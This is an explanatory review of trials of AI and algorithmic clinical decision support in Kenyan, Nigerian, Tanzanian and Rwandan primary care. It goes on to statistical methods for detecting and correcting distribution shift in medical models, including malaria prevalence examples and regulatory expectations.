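Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. The tool sends the officer's notes to a language model, GPT-4o in the studies below, and returns advice on diagnosis and treatment. Officers had to click a button to use the first version. The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

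*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had used the first version. In 115 visits (7.8%), the advice included a potentially harmful recommendation, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared in the officer's final notes. The physicians found a safety concern in the officers' first notes in 547 visits (37%), and the final notes removed or reduced the risk in only 118 of these (22%). Follow-up reviews found no patient whom the advice had harmed. The study had no comparison group.

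Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Their audit of the most serious cases found that many were matters of judgement and that most involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. An officer who then left the notes unchanged could count as having adopted harmful advice.

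Some mistakes came from differences between Nairobi and the settings that most medical text describes. The model read "FGC", the officers' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Agweyu and colleagues say that inappropriate advice was often poorly suited to Kenyan clinics, for instance because it recommended tests they did not have. However, the reviewers classed only 3 of the 115 harmful responses as unsuited to the local context, compared with 54 as inappropriate medication and 37 as missed possible diagnoses. Some of these may also have had local causes.

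*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the second version in almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave a random half of the officers in each clinic access to it. Physicians who did not know which officers had access rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In March and April 2025, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

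In February, treatment errors had been only 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The model was the same in both periods, but Penda had adjusted the alerts, made the tool faster and started coaching officers who ignored red alerts. The tool also ran for officers without access, but they couldn't see its alerts. At the start, both groups finished 35–40% of their visits with a red alert unresolved. By the end, this share fell to 20% among officers with access and stayed at about 40% among the others. The larger benefit in March and April therefore came mostly from how the staff used the tool, rather than from a better match between the model and the patients.

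The physicians rated notes, so a tool that improved only the notes could appear to have improved care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Among the 38% of patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those treated with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

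### A randomized trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* measured patient outcomes. At Penda's 16 clinics, 103 officers were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025. Research assistants who did not know the assignments called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed. Failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, emergency referral, a missed diagnosis and death.

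Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The result probably reversed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The clinic in Kawangware contributed 329 patients to the tool group and 24 to the other. If clinics with higher failure rates contributed more patients to the tool group, the raw percentages would hide a benefit. The tool's effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

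The officers' behaviour may explain part of this result. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert outputs to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases. Penda had coached officers during its own rollout, whereas the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. Some officers in the control group may also have learned from the tool before the trial, which would make the two groups more alike. The first version was available throughout Penda's clinics in 2024, and the rollout of the second ended four days before the trial began.

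The trial provides almost no evidence about malaria, so it can't show whether the tool would help where the disease is common. About 60% of the patients had a febrile or infectious illness, but only 59 of the 9,347 received an antimalarial. Among those 59, officers prescribed it without a positive test to 6 of the 30 patients seen with the tool and 7 of the 29 seen without it. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it.

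### Advice checked against malaria tests in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's advice with laboratory results at two clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients between January and May 2025, wrote a plan for each, received the model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them, so the study could count cases that both the worker and the physician would have missed.

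| Share of patients | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested under the worker's first plan | 54.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Tested under the plan revised after advice | 50.4% | 11.6% | 14.5% |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 24.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| With an abnormal result | 2.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% |

Malaria was rare because the study took place in the dry season. Without the model's advice, the workers would still have tested more than half the patients, and the advice reduced this only slightly. It led them to drop 30 malaria tests that were negative and one that was positive. In the positive case, the model had advised the worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the antimalarial in the plan.

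Dropping 31 malaria tests is a small risk when 2.6% of patients have malaria. If half the patients had it, as in Lubango in May and June, dropping 31 tests without regard to symptoms would miss about 15 cases. The study did not extend into the malaria season, so it can't show whether the model would have recommended more tests then. For anaemia, the model's advice added 27 tests, of which one was positive. Testing 27 patients at random would have found about three cases, so the model was probably not good at choosing whom to test.

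On-site physicians found errors in 64% of the first plans and saw no clear improvement after the advice. In a selected group of 59 patients, the share of plans in which they found an error fell by 4 percentage points, compared with 16 points for academic physicians who read only the notes. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, for which the academics valued additional treatment more highly. The academics may be right about the long-term benefit, but the study adds to the evidence from Nairobi that notes can improve without care improving.

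Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether poor data had degraded the model's advice. They replaced the worker's description of each patient with the physician's and generated new advice. The recommended tests became somewhat more like the physician's choices, but the recommended drugs hardly changed, so incomplete records explain only part of the problem. The workers were also poor at filtering the advice. Of all the changes the model suggested, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes the workers followed. However, the physicians are an imperfect standard, since they too would have missed most cases of anaemia and urinary infection.

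Other deployments have produced even less evidence on outcomes. Gabriel and colleagues, for example, created test cases from the first weeks of a clinical tool's use in Nigeria, but their study did not follow up the patients.

### An algorithm designed for African clinics

ePOCT+ is a set of clinical rules on a tablet, designed for sick children in primary care. It guides the health worker through the symptoms and signs to check, recommends tests and proposes diagnoses and treatments. It also adds measurements that such clinics often lack, namely oxygen saturation, haemoglobin and the blood marker CRP.

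Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly assigned 40 Tanzanian health facilities to usual care or to ePOCT+, an algorithm that staff use on a tablet. The study covered 44,306 consultations with children under 15. At their first visit, 23.2% of children received antibiotics with ePOCT+, compared with 70.1% under usual care. A week later, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% in the usual-care group had not improved or had needed an unplanned hospital admission. Staff at the ePOCT+ facilities used the tablet in only 76% of consultations, and the antibiotic figures exclude consultations without it. Even if every child treated without the tablet had received antibiotics, the difference would still have been 34 percentage points.

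This is the strongest result from any of these deployments, but the trial can't show how much the rules contributed, because the ePOCT+ facilities also received new tests, mentoring and feedback on their prescribing. Tan and colleagues note that other digital algorithms had reduced antibiotic use less, or not at all, in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda. They suggest that differences in the algorithms, training, staff skills and how common malaria is may explain the varying results.

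How common malaria is could greatly affect how much ePOCT+ reduces antibiotic prescriptions. Among children with a positive malaria test, it reduced prescriptions by only 19 percentage points, compared with 46 points overall. If half the children at another clinic had malaria, the tool would appear less effective there, with an overall reduction of about 34 points, even if its effect in each group stayed the same.

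Health workers still missed many observations despite the tablet's prompts. Research assistants watched 225 consultations in each group, and *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children* reports that health workers checked 46% of 14 major symptoms and signs with ePOCT+ and 26% without it. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* reports that workers at the ePOCT+ facilities checked many individual signs no more often than workers at the other facilities. If a worker enters "no" for a sign that nobody checked, the algorithm treats the sign as absent. Workers prescribed antibiotics in 37% of the observed ePOCT+ consultations, compared with 23% in the main trial, perhaps because some of the observed workers did not use the tablet.

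### Before-and-after studies, trials and incident reports

Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, tested ePOCT+ at 32 health centres in a part of Rwanda where malaria is common. Half the centres used it from the start, and the others began after five months. The team did not assign the centres at random, but the staggered start let them compare centres with and without ePOCT+ in the same months, and compare the late-starting centres before and after they began using it. The Rwandan figures in the last column of the table also include deaths.

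| Comparison | Antibiotics without ePOCT+ | Antibiotics with ePOCT+ | Relative risk of clinical failure | Relative risk of unplanned hospital admission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanzania, randomized | 70.1% | 23.2% | 0.97 (0.85–1.10) | 1.14 (0.77–1.69) |
| Rwanda, between centres | 70.5% | 24.5% | 1.07 (0.97–1.18) | 1.88 (1.11–3.15) |
| Rwanda, before and after | 70.5% | 27.5% | 1.00 (0.92–1.10) | no difference found |

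The comparison between centres suggests that ePOCT+ nearly doubled unplanned admissions. Kulinkina and colleagues think the centres using it from the start probably had sicker patients, because the same increase did not appear when the other centres adopted it. A before-and-after comparison removes stable differences between centres, but it can't separate a tool's effect from a change of season. If severe infections were less common in the second five months, this comparison could have missed a real harm. The Tanzanian trial makes a doubling unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller increase.

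Before-and-after studies are most convincing when the change is large and sudden. A fall in antibiotic prescriptions from 70% to 27%, for example, is too large for ordinary seasonal variation to explain. These studies are much weaker evidence on malaria diagnoses, which can triple within a year for reasons unrelated to any tool, as they did in Lubango.

Randomized trials can establish whether adding a tool improved care for patients at the trial sites. They do not measure whether the model was less accurate there than where it was developed, and a model that remains accurate can still fail because staff ignore it. Predicting the tool's effect at another clinic also requires knowing how that clinic's patients, tests and staff differ from those in the trial.

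**Incident reports** can show that a failure happens and how, but not how often. Any staff member at Penda can report a safety concern, and Korom and colleagues found no report of the tool's advice actively causing harm. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers linked none of the 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths to the tool. Even if they were right about every case, zero harmful events in 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. Reports can also miss the errors that matter most in fever, because a patient whose malaria went undiagnosed may seek help at another clinic.

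### How a tool changes later data

Feverish children in the Rwandan study were 27% more likely to be tested for malaria when clinics used ePOCT+. This could distort a clinic's records, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Of every 1,000 feverish children at a clinic, 200 have malaria, both before and after it adopts the tool. Before, staff test the 500 who seem most likely to have malaria and find 150 cases, so 30% of tests are positive. Afterwards, they test 635 and find 165 cases, so 26% are positive. Recorded cases have risen by 10% and the share of positive tests has fallen. A team that used either figure to update a model's prior would be correcting for a change in prevalence that had not happened.

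This matters for plans to update ePOCT+, whose tablets send each case to a central database and can receive new versions of the algorithm. DYNAMIC, the project behind the Tanzanian and Rwandan studies, planned to use such data to adapt the rules to local conditions, including how common each disease is. But staff at the Tanzanian ePOCT+ facilities tested only 10,225 of 23,593 children for malaria, so its share among all the children is uncertain. Of those tests, 18.4% were positive, but the share among all the children would be only 8% if none of the untested children had malaria. An earlier version, described in *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests*, avoided this uncertainty by testing every feverish child for malaria.

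Treatment also affects what a later model can learn. If ePOCT+ leads staff to give antibiotics to most children with a high CRP, many of those children will recover because of the drugs. A model fitted to the new records could then learn that a high CRP is fairly harmless. The pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk for the same reason.

Staff may also change what they write. During Penda's rollout, the share of visits in which an officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as officers learning to avoid common mistakes. Officers may also have learned what their notes must contain to avoid a red alert, since the model's output determines when one appears. Penda could distinguish this change from a change in its patients only because it also ran the tool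 silently for officers without access, a comparison that is unavailable to a clinic that gives everyone the tool on the same day.

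## How a shift is detected

To check whether its patients still resemble the ones a model was trained on, a clinic has to compare a reference sample from the source population with a sample of its own recent patients. The two always differ a little by chance, so the clinic needs a statistical test. The test returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same population. If the clinic raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%, it will get a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. The power of the test is the probability of an alarm when a shift of a given size has occurred.

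### Comparisons that need no diagnoses

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the usual tests and compares how well they work. The simplest approach is to test each input separately. For a measurement such as temperature, the paper uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative curves. If 40% of source patients and 65% of recent patients have a temperature of 38.2 °C or less, and the gap is smaller at every other temperature, the statistic is 0.25.

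A model with 20 inputs needs 20 such tests. If the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is then 64%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so an input raises the alarm only if its p-value is below 0.25%.

Testing each finding separately can miss a change in how findings occur together. Suppose that at one site half the patients have both a cough and diarrhoea and the rest have neither, while at another site half have only a cough and the rest have only diarrhoea. Each finding is equally common at both sites, so testing them separately will not show a difference.

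**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares whole patients instead. It requires a measure of similarity between two patients, usually one that equals 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between source and target.

For the cough and diarrhoea example, let the similarity be 1 if two patients have the same findings and 0 otherwise. Two patients from the same site match half the time, and two from different sites never match, so MMD² = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1. If the sites had the same mix of patients, MMD² would be close to 0. To get a p-value, the analyst pools the patients, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the one between the two sites.

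A clinic can also compare **the model's outputs** in the two periods. This reduces hundreds of measurements per patient, or thousands of pixels per image, to a few probabilities. Lipton and colleagues showed that, under label shift, any change in the frequencies of the diagnoses changes the distribution of outputs, provided that the confusion matrix is invertible. This comparison misses any change that doesn't affect the outputs.

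In the last method, the analyst trains a second model, a **source-versus-target classifier**, on half the patients to tell which sample each came from, then tests it on the other half. If the samples are equally large and come from the same population, the classifier can do no better than guessing. With 200 patients in the test half, 115 or more correct answers would be significantly better than guessing. Guillon and colleagues trained such a classifier to separate public blood-film images from those of Hospital A, and its 95% accuracy clearly showed that the images differed.

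### Checking the model against confirmed diagnoses

These methods all compare patients or outputs, so they don't measure whether the model's predictions are correct. To measure that, the clinic needs a local sample of patients with confirmed diagnoses. It can then calculate sensitivity and specificity and compare predicted with observed frequencies.

Suppose a model based on the earlier invented finding, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%, was fitted in Lubango in September and October, when 16.4% of fever patients had malaria. If the model were used unchanged in May and June, its average predicted probability of malaria would be 22%, while tests would find malaria in 55.5% of patients. The calibration check would detect this difference at once, but the AUC would not change.

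The patients must be sampled at random, because staff who test only those they suspect of having malaria will overestimate how common it is. The confirmed diagnoses must also use the same definitions as the model's original labels. A clinic that mistakes a difference in definitions, called annotation shift, for a failure of the model will correct the wrong thing. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026) proposes a way to diagnose annotation shift.

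### How many patients reveal the malaria season

The number of patients needed depends mainly on the size of the change. To compare two frequencies p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at a two-sided 5% level, each period needs

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p̄ is the average of the two frequencies. For Lubango's change from 16.4% to 55.5%, this gives (1.33 + 0.52)²/0.391², or about 23 tested patients per period.

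If the clinic watches only the model's outputs, it sees a smaller change. The share of patients flagged rises from 38.2% to 57.8%, which is half the real difference. Halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it, and the formula gives about 102 patients per period.

| Change in malaria | Patients tested per period | Patients per period, outputs only |
| --- | --- | --- |
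| 16.4% to 55.5% | 23 | 102 |
| 16.4% to 21.4% | about 960 | about 6,000 |

Monitoring outputs may still be cheaper, since it requires no tests. Either method would easily detect the seasonal change in a hospital as busy as those in Lubango, but would be of little use to a small clinic trying to detect a rise of five percentage points. To detect unusual changes, a clinic should also compare May with the previous May, or the normal seasonal change will set off the alarm every year.

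Staff cannot tell from the outputs alone why more patients are being flagged. The share flagged would also reach 57.8% if malaria stayed at 16.4% and an influenza epidemic raised the proportion of other patients with the finding from 30% to 53%. A nurse who assumed the alarm meant more malaria would then treat many people for the wrong disease. Testing 23 patients in each period would usually distinguish an influenza epidemic from a malaria season this large.

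### Experiments with simulated shifts

Rabanser and colleagues tried the methods on small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They added noise, rotated or shifted the pictures, or removed some of the pictures in one category, and counted how often each test detected the change. The table gives the share of simulated shifts detected.

| What the test compared | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
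| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's outputs, one test per category | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one test each | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Compressed images, by MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Source-versus-target classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Comparing outputs worked best overall, even for shifts that were not label shifts. The classifier did badly with few images because it has to learn the difference before it can detect a shift. Removing images from one category, the closest equivalent to a change in prevalence, was among the hardest shifts to detect. The output test detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. But each category was only about a tenth of the data, so the change was much smaller than the one in Lubango.

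*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) reports a different ranking of the methods, with the source-versus-target classifier best. The study used 130,486 photographs of the retina and simulated changes in image quality and in the mix of patients by sex, ethnicity and other illnesses. With 500 training images from each population and 500 more for testing, the classifier always detected a change in image quality or in how many patients had other illnesses. But it needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the sex ratio 79% of the time, and the other methods failed to detect that change.

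The two results are compatible if different shifts need different tests, as *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* found on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Changes in prevalence were easiest to detect in the model's outputs, while changes in scanner or patient mix were easiest to detect in general image features extracted by a network trained without diagnostic labels. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected only 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the feature-based tests detected at least 80%. Running both kinds of test was the most reliable choice overall, and clinics have good reason to run both because they can't know in advance which shift will occur.

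### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model predicts every day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts, they compared the model's outputs using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They chose this combination of outputs and MMD after testing several combinations on artificial shifts.

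Two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version. The monitor found no shift, although the change had looked important. At another hospital, staff changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, D-dimer and BNP. The monitor detected both changes, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Changes in ordering habits can therefore matter more than changes in equipment. This could also affect any fever model whose users start to test more or fewer patients for malaria.

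The test flagged a shift when a model trained at community hospitals was moved to academic ones, but not when a model was moved the other way. The two patient groups differ by the same amount in both directions, but the results can differ because the test compares outputs and each direction involved a different model. The effect on performance also varied by age. Among patients aged 65 or older, the AUC fell by 0.05. Among younger patients, it rose by 0.07, while the area under the precision–recall curve fell by 0.26. The latter can fall simply because deaths are rarer, so the model may not have become worse at ranking these patients.

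The choice of period also mattered. The team found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 pandemic with the years before it. When they used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling several months had obscured it, much as the overall figure of 32.4% for Lubango obscures a large difference between two seasons.

Short windows lead to more false alarms, and a clinic that tests every day at the 5% level can expect about 18 a year. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends statistical control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production. The chart plots a summary figure over time, such as the share of patients flagged, and shows limits for its normal variation. Its designer sets the limits to keep false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as early as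 possible. After an alarm, staff look for the cause, which could be anything from an epidemic to a broken thermometer.

### Naming the type of shift

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a diagnosis of its own, since the prior correction suits a change in prevalence and can do damage after a change of scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification* proposes a procedure for images that needs no new labels:

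1. Compare both the outputs and the image features of the reference and recent samples. Stop if neither differs.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the outputs, and resample the reference images to match it.
3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ, call the change a prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, some other change is present. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

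With 1,000 recent images, the procedure correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500, it correctly identified 89% of scanner changes. These are good results, but the experiments included only the types of shift that the procedure can identify. It can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, a limitation stated in the paper.

The method could also easily give a wrong answer in fever. In the invented clinic where 40% of patients have malaria and partial immunity has made the finding less common among those with malaria, 42% of all patients have the finding. From this finding alone, step 2 would estimate malaria prevalence at 24%, the resampled reference would match perfectly, and step 3 would report a prevalence shift. Comparing more findings would make such a match less likely.

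### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A low p-value means that two samples probably differ, but the difference may not matter. With enough patients, a test will detect changes too small to affect care. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which were supposedly a random split of the same data. The sixes leaned slightly to the right in the training set, and the team classed this difference as harmless using its own check for harmful shifts.

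In the retinal study, for example, the change in the mix of men and women that took 30,000 images to detect would hardly have mattered, because the model found 66% of the cases needing referral in women and 65% in men. Ethnicity mattered much more, with sensitivity ranging from 50% to 79% between groups, but the classifier detected shifts towards the smaller ethnic groups with only a few hundred training images.

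Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. The source-versus-target classifier identifies the new cases that look least like the source, and an expert labels them. If the diagnostic model gets many of these cases wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases in the sample. Because the most unusual cases may be harder than the rest, the model's accuracy on them can serve as a warning but not as an estimate of its accuracy for all patients.

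An unchanged AUC can be misleading. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto. A monitor that combined image features with model outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, though with a delay. The model's average AUC for 14 findings stayed about the same during this shift, but COVID-19 was not one of those findings, so the average can't show whether the model was still useful for patients who had it.

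The reverse problem is a harmful change that leaves the inputs the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination. It would greatly overestimate the risk of death after vaccination, because a patient with the same findings would then be less likely to die.

The same could happen with fever. Suppose malaria falls from 16.4% to 4% of patients at a clinic and is replaced by dengue, a viral infection in which the invented finding is just as common. The finding would still be present in 38.2% of patients, but the probability of malaria in those who have it would fall from 34% to 8%. No comparison of inputs or outputs could detect this, however many patients it included. Testing a few dozen patients for malaria might detect it, and testing a few hundred almost certainly would.

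### Monitoring without a laboratory

Malaria is the easiest cause of fever to monitor at a rural health post, because a rapid diagnostic test (RDT) gives a result within half an hour. But checking the model takes many more tests than noticing a change of season. To detect a fall in the finding's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, a clinic needs about 82 malaria patients in each period. If 16.4% of fever patients have malaria, the clinic must test about 500 of them per period. A health post that sees five fever patients a day would need 100 days to do this, and the season would have changed by then.

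For most other causes of fever, a confirmed diagnosis comes late or never. Even with research tests, half the patients in Moshi never got one. A model could therefore misclassify bloodstream infections as viral fevers for months without the errors appearing in a clinic's records.

Kore and colleagues suggest monitoring unlabelled data and paying for confirmed diagnoses only when it raises an alarm. This saves money, but small clinics may wait a long time for the alarm. When the team increased the proportion of men, samples of 500 X-rays never gave a p-value below 10%, even when men selected for the purpose made up half of the recent sample. With 4,000 X-rays, the test detected the change once these men made up 40%. The dengue example would raise no alarm at all. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, therefore combines monitoring of inputs and predicted risks with periodic checks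 of the model on new patients. At a health post, such a check could be as simple as giving every tenth fever patient an RDT, whatever the model predicts.

Even a regular audit can miss a shift if it samples patients by fixed quotas. If a clinic always audits 50 children and 50 adults, its overall accuracy won't change when the proportion of children among its patients rises, even if the model is much less accurate for them. Kore and colleagues give a similar example with men and women, and recommend using drift detection to keep the audit sample representative.

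### What regulators ask for

Regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States treat diagnostic software as a medical device and expect its manufacturer to keep monitoring it after release. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. The main requirement is that developers show that a device works as it should in ordinary use and continues to do so for as long as it is in service. Koch and colleagues describe similar duties elsewhere. Manufacturers must keep monitoring products in use, which is called post-market surveillance, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation has made this duty stricter.

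The expert group wants manufacturers to judge a drift by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients, so a significant p-value alone would not be enough to decide what to do. In one of its examples, a software update to mammography equipment tripled the number of women an AI system recalled for further tests, although nobody had changed the AI. A simple chart of the recall rate would have shown the problem, but the AI's manufacturer would have needed to see the hospital's figures and know about the update.

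Hospitals also have a part in monitoring. Draft guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, a professional body rather than a regulator, covers both the AI tool and its working environment, including tracking the tool's accuracy and consistency and identifying errors and biases.

The rules on changing a model after an alarm are less settled. A manufacturer can describe its intended updates in a predetermined change control plan, which British, American and EU regulators accept in different forms. But Subasri and colleagues say current rules do not clearly define which parts of a continually learning system may change after authorisation. Each regulator's rules also apply only to products within its jurisdiction, so they do not by themselves oblige anyone to monitor a fever model at a health post in Mozambique.

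## How well corrections work

Once a clinic knows that its patients differ from the source population, it can adjust the model's probabilities or threshold, retrain the model, or replace it. The local data required ranges from none to thousands of patients. Remedies that need little data rely on stronger assumptions about what stays the same between the two populations.

### Adjusting for local disease frequency

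The cheapest remedy is the prior correction, which needs only an estimate of how common each diagnosis is locally. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, build a workflow for medical images around it:

1. Estimate the local frequency of each diagnosis, and check that the disease causes the image and not the reverse.
2. Recalibrate the model on labelled source images, weighting each one by the local frequency of its diagnosis divided by the source frequency.
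3. Score the model by its expected cost, which is the cost of each kind of error multiplied by how often it would occur at the local frequencies.
4. For each patient, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.
5. Test the result on local patients.

Neural networks often give badly calibrated probabilities, and a plain prior correction would leave that error in place. Step 2 corrects for both miscalibration and the change in prevalence. It divides the model's raw scores by one number, which makes the predictions more or less extreme, and adds a separate number for each diagnosis, which shifts the predictions towards locally common diagnoses. Temperature scaling, a popular method, fits only the first number, so it can't correct for a change in prevalence.

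Step 4 is to choose a treatment threshold. Suppose that missing a case of malaria does nine times as much harm as treating someone unnecessarily. If p is the probability of malaria, treatment has the lower expected harm when 9p is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold is 10%. In Lubango in September and October, a nurse using the invented finding from earlier would treat patients who have it (34%) but not the others (5%). In May and June the corrected probabilities are 77% and 26%. Both exceed 10%, so the nurse would treat everyone and the model would no longer affect any decision.

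Godau and colleagues tested the workflow on 30 public imaging tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy, and made one diagnosis up to ten times as common as another in the test images. With the workflow, calibration error stayed close to zero, and expected cost fell by an average of 25% compared with the uncorrected models. Small errors in the estimated frequencies had little effect. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not generalize to the test images. Few researchers seem to take such precautions. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

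The team created the shifts by removing images from a single collection, so each disease looked the same before and after. The experiment therefore confirms that the correction works when label shift holds, but it can't show how often label shift holds in practice. The shifts were also far smaller than the one between the Chongqing series and Lubango in May.

A correct probability can still be of little use to a doctor. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes RARE25, a competition to detect early cancer in photographs of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. Eleven teams trained models on 3,095 images from two Dutch hospitals, and the organisers tested them on 26,408 images. The table shows the winning model's results at a threshold that catches 90% of the cancers.

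| Share of test images with cancer | Flagged images that show cancer | False alarms per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% (full test set) | 32% | 2 |
| 1% (resampled to match routine check-ups) | 3.5% | 28 |

The winning model had an AUC of 0.92 on the full set, which doesn't show that it raised 28 false alarms per cancer. Its developers, from the same research division as Godau, had recalibrated it for the expected prevalence of 1%, but that can't be why they won. With two possible answers, this recalibration doesn't change how the images are ranked, and the number of false alarms at 90% sensitivity depends only on the ranking. The advantage more likely came from averaging 40 models and from pretraining on other endoscopy images. With recalibration, a doctor can learn that a flagged image has a 3.5% chance of showing cancer, but only a better model or a second test can raise that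 figure.

A single prior per disease may also be too crude. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested their age-specific correction on the records of 33,166 intensive care patients. In one experiment, the prevalence of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was 10% at all ages in the source data. In the target data, it was still 10% among younger patients but 60% among those over 60. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 53% without correction, 62% after correcting the overall prior and 72% after the age-specific correction.

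Much of this gain probably comes from age alone. If the two age groups were the same size, diagnosing the disease in everyone over 60 would score 77%. A clinic that knows how common malaria is in each age group may therefore learn more from those rates than from a complicated model that ignores them.

### Reweighting the source patients

Importance weighting is a remedy for covariate shift. It requires a description of the local patients but none of their diagnoses. Developers retrain the model and give each source patient the weight

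w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which is how common that patient's findings are in the target population divided by how common they are in the source. When there are too many findings to count every combination, a source-versus-target classifier can supply the weights. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a patient a 90% probability of coming from the target, the weight is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

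Suppose that 50 of 1,000 source patients (5%) are young children, compared with 70% of patients at the clinic. Each child gets a weight of 0.70/0.05 = 14, and everyone else gets 0.30/0.95 = 0.316. The weighted data now have the right mix of ages, but they depend heavily on 50 children. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 50 × 14² + 950 × 0.316², or about 9,895. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000/9,895, or about 101. An estimate of the model's error rate from these data would have a standard error roughly three times that of an estimate from 1,000 unweighted patients.

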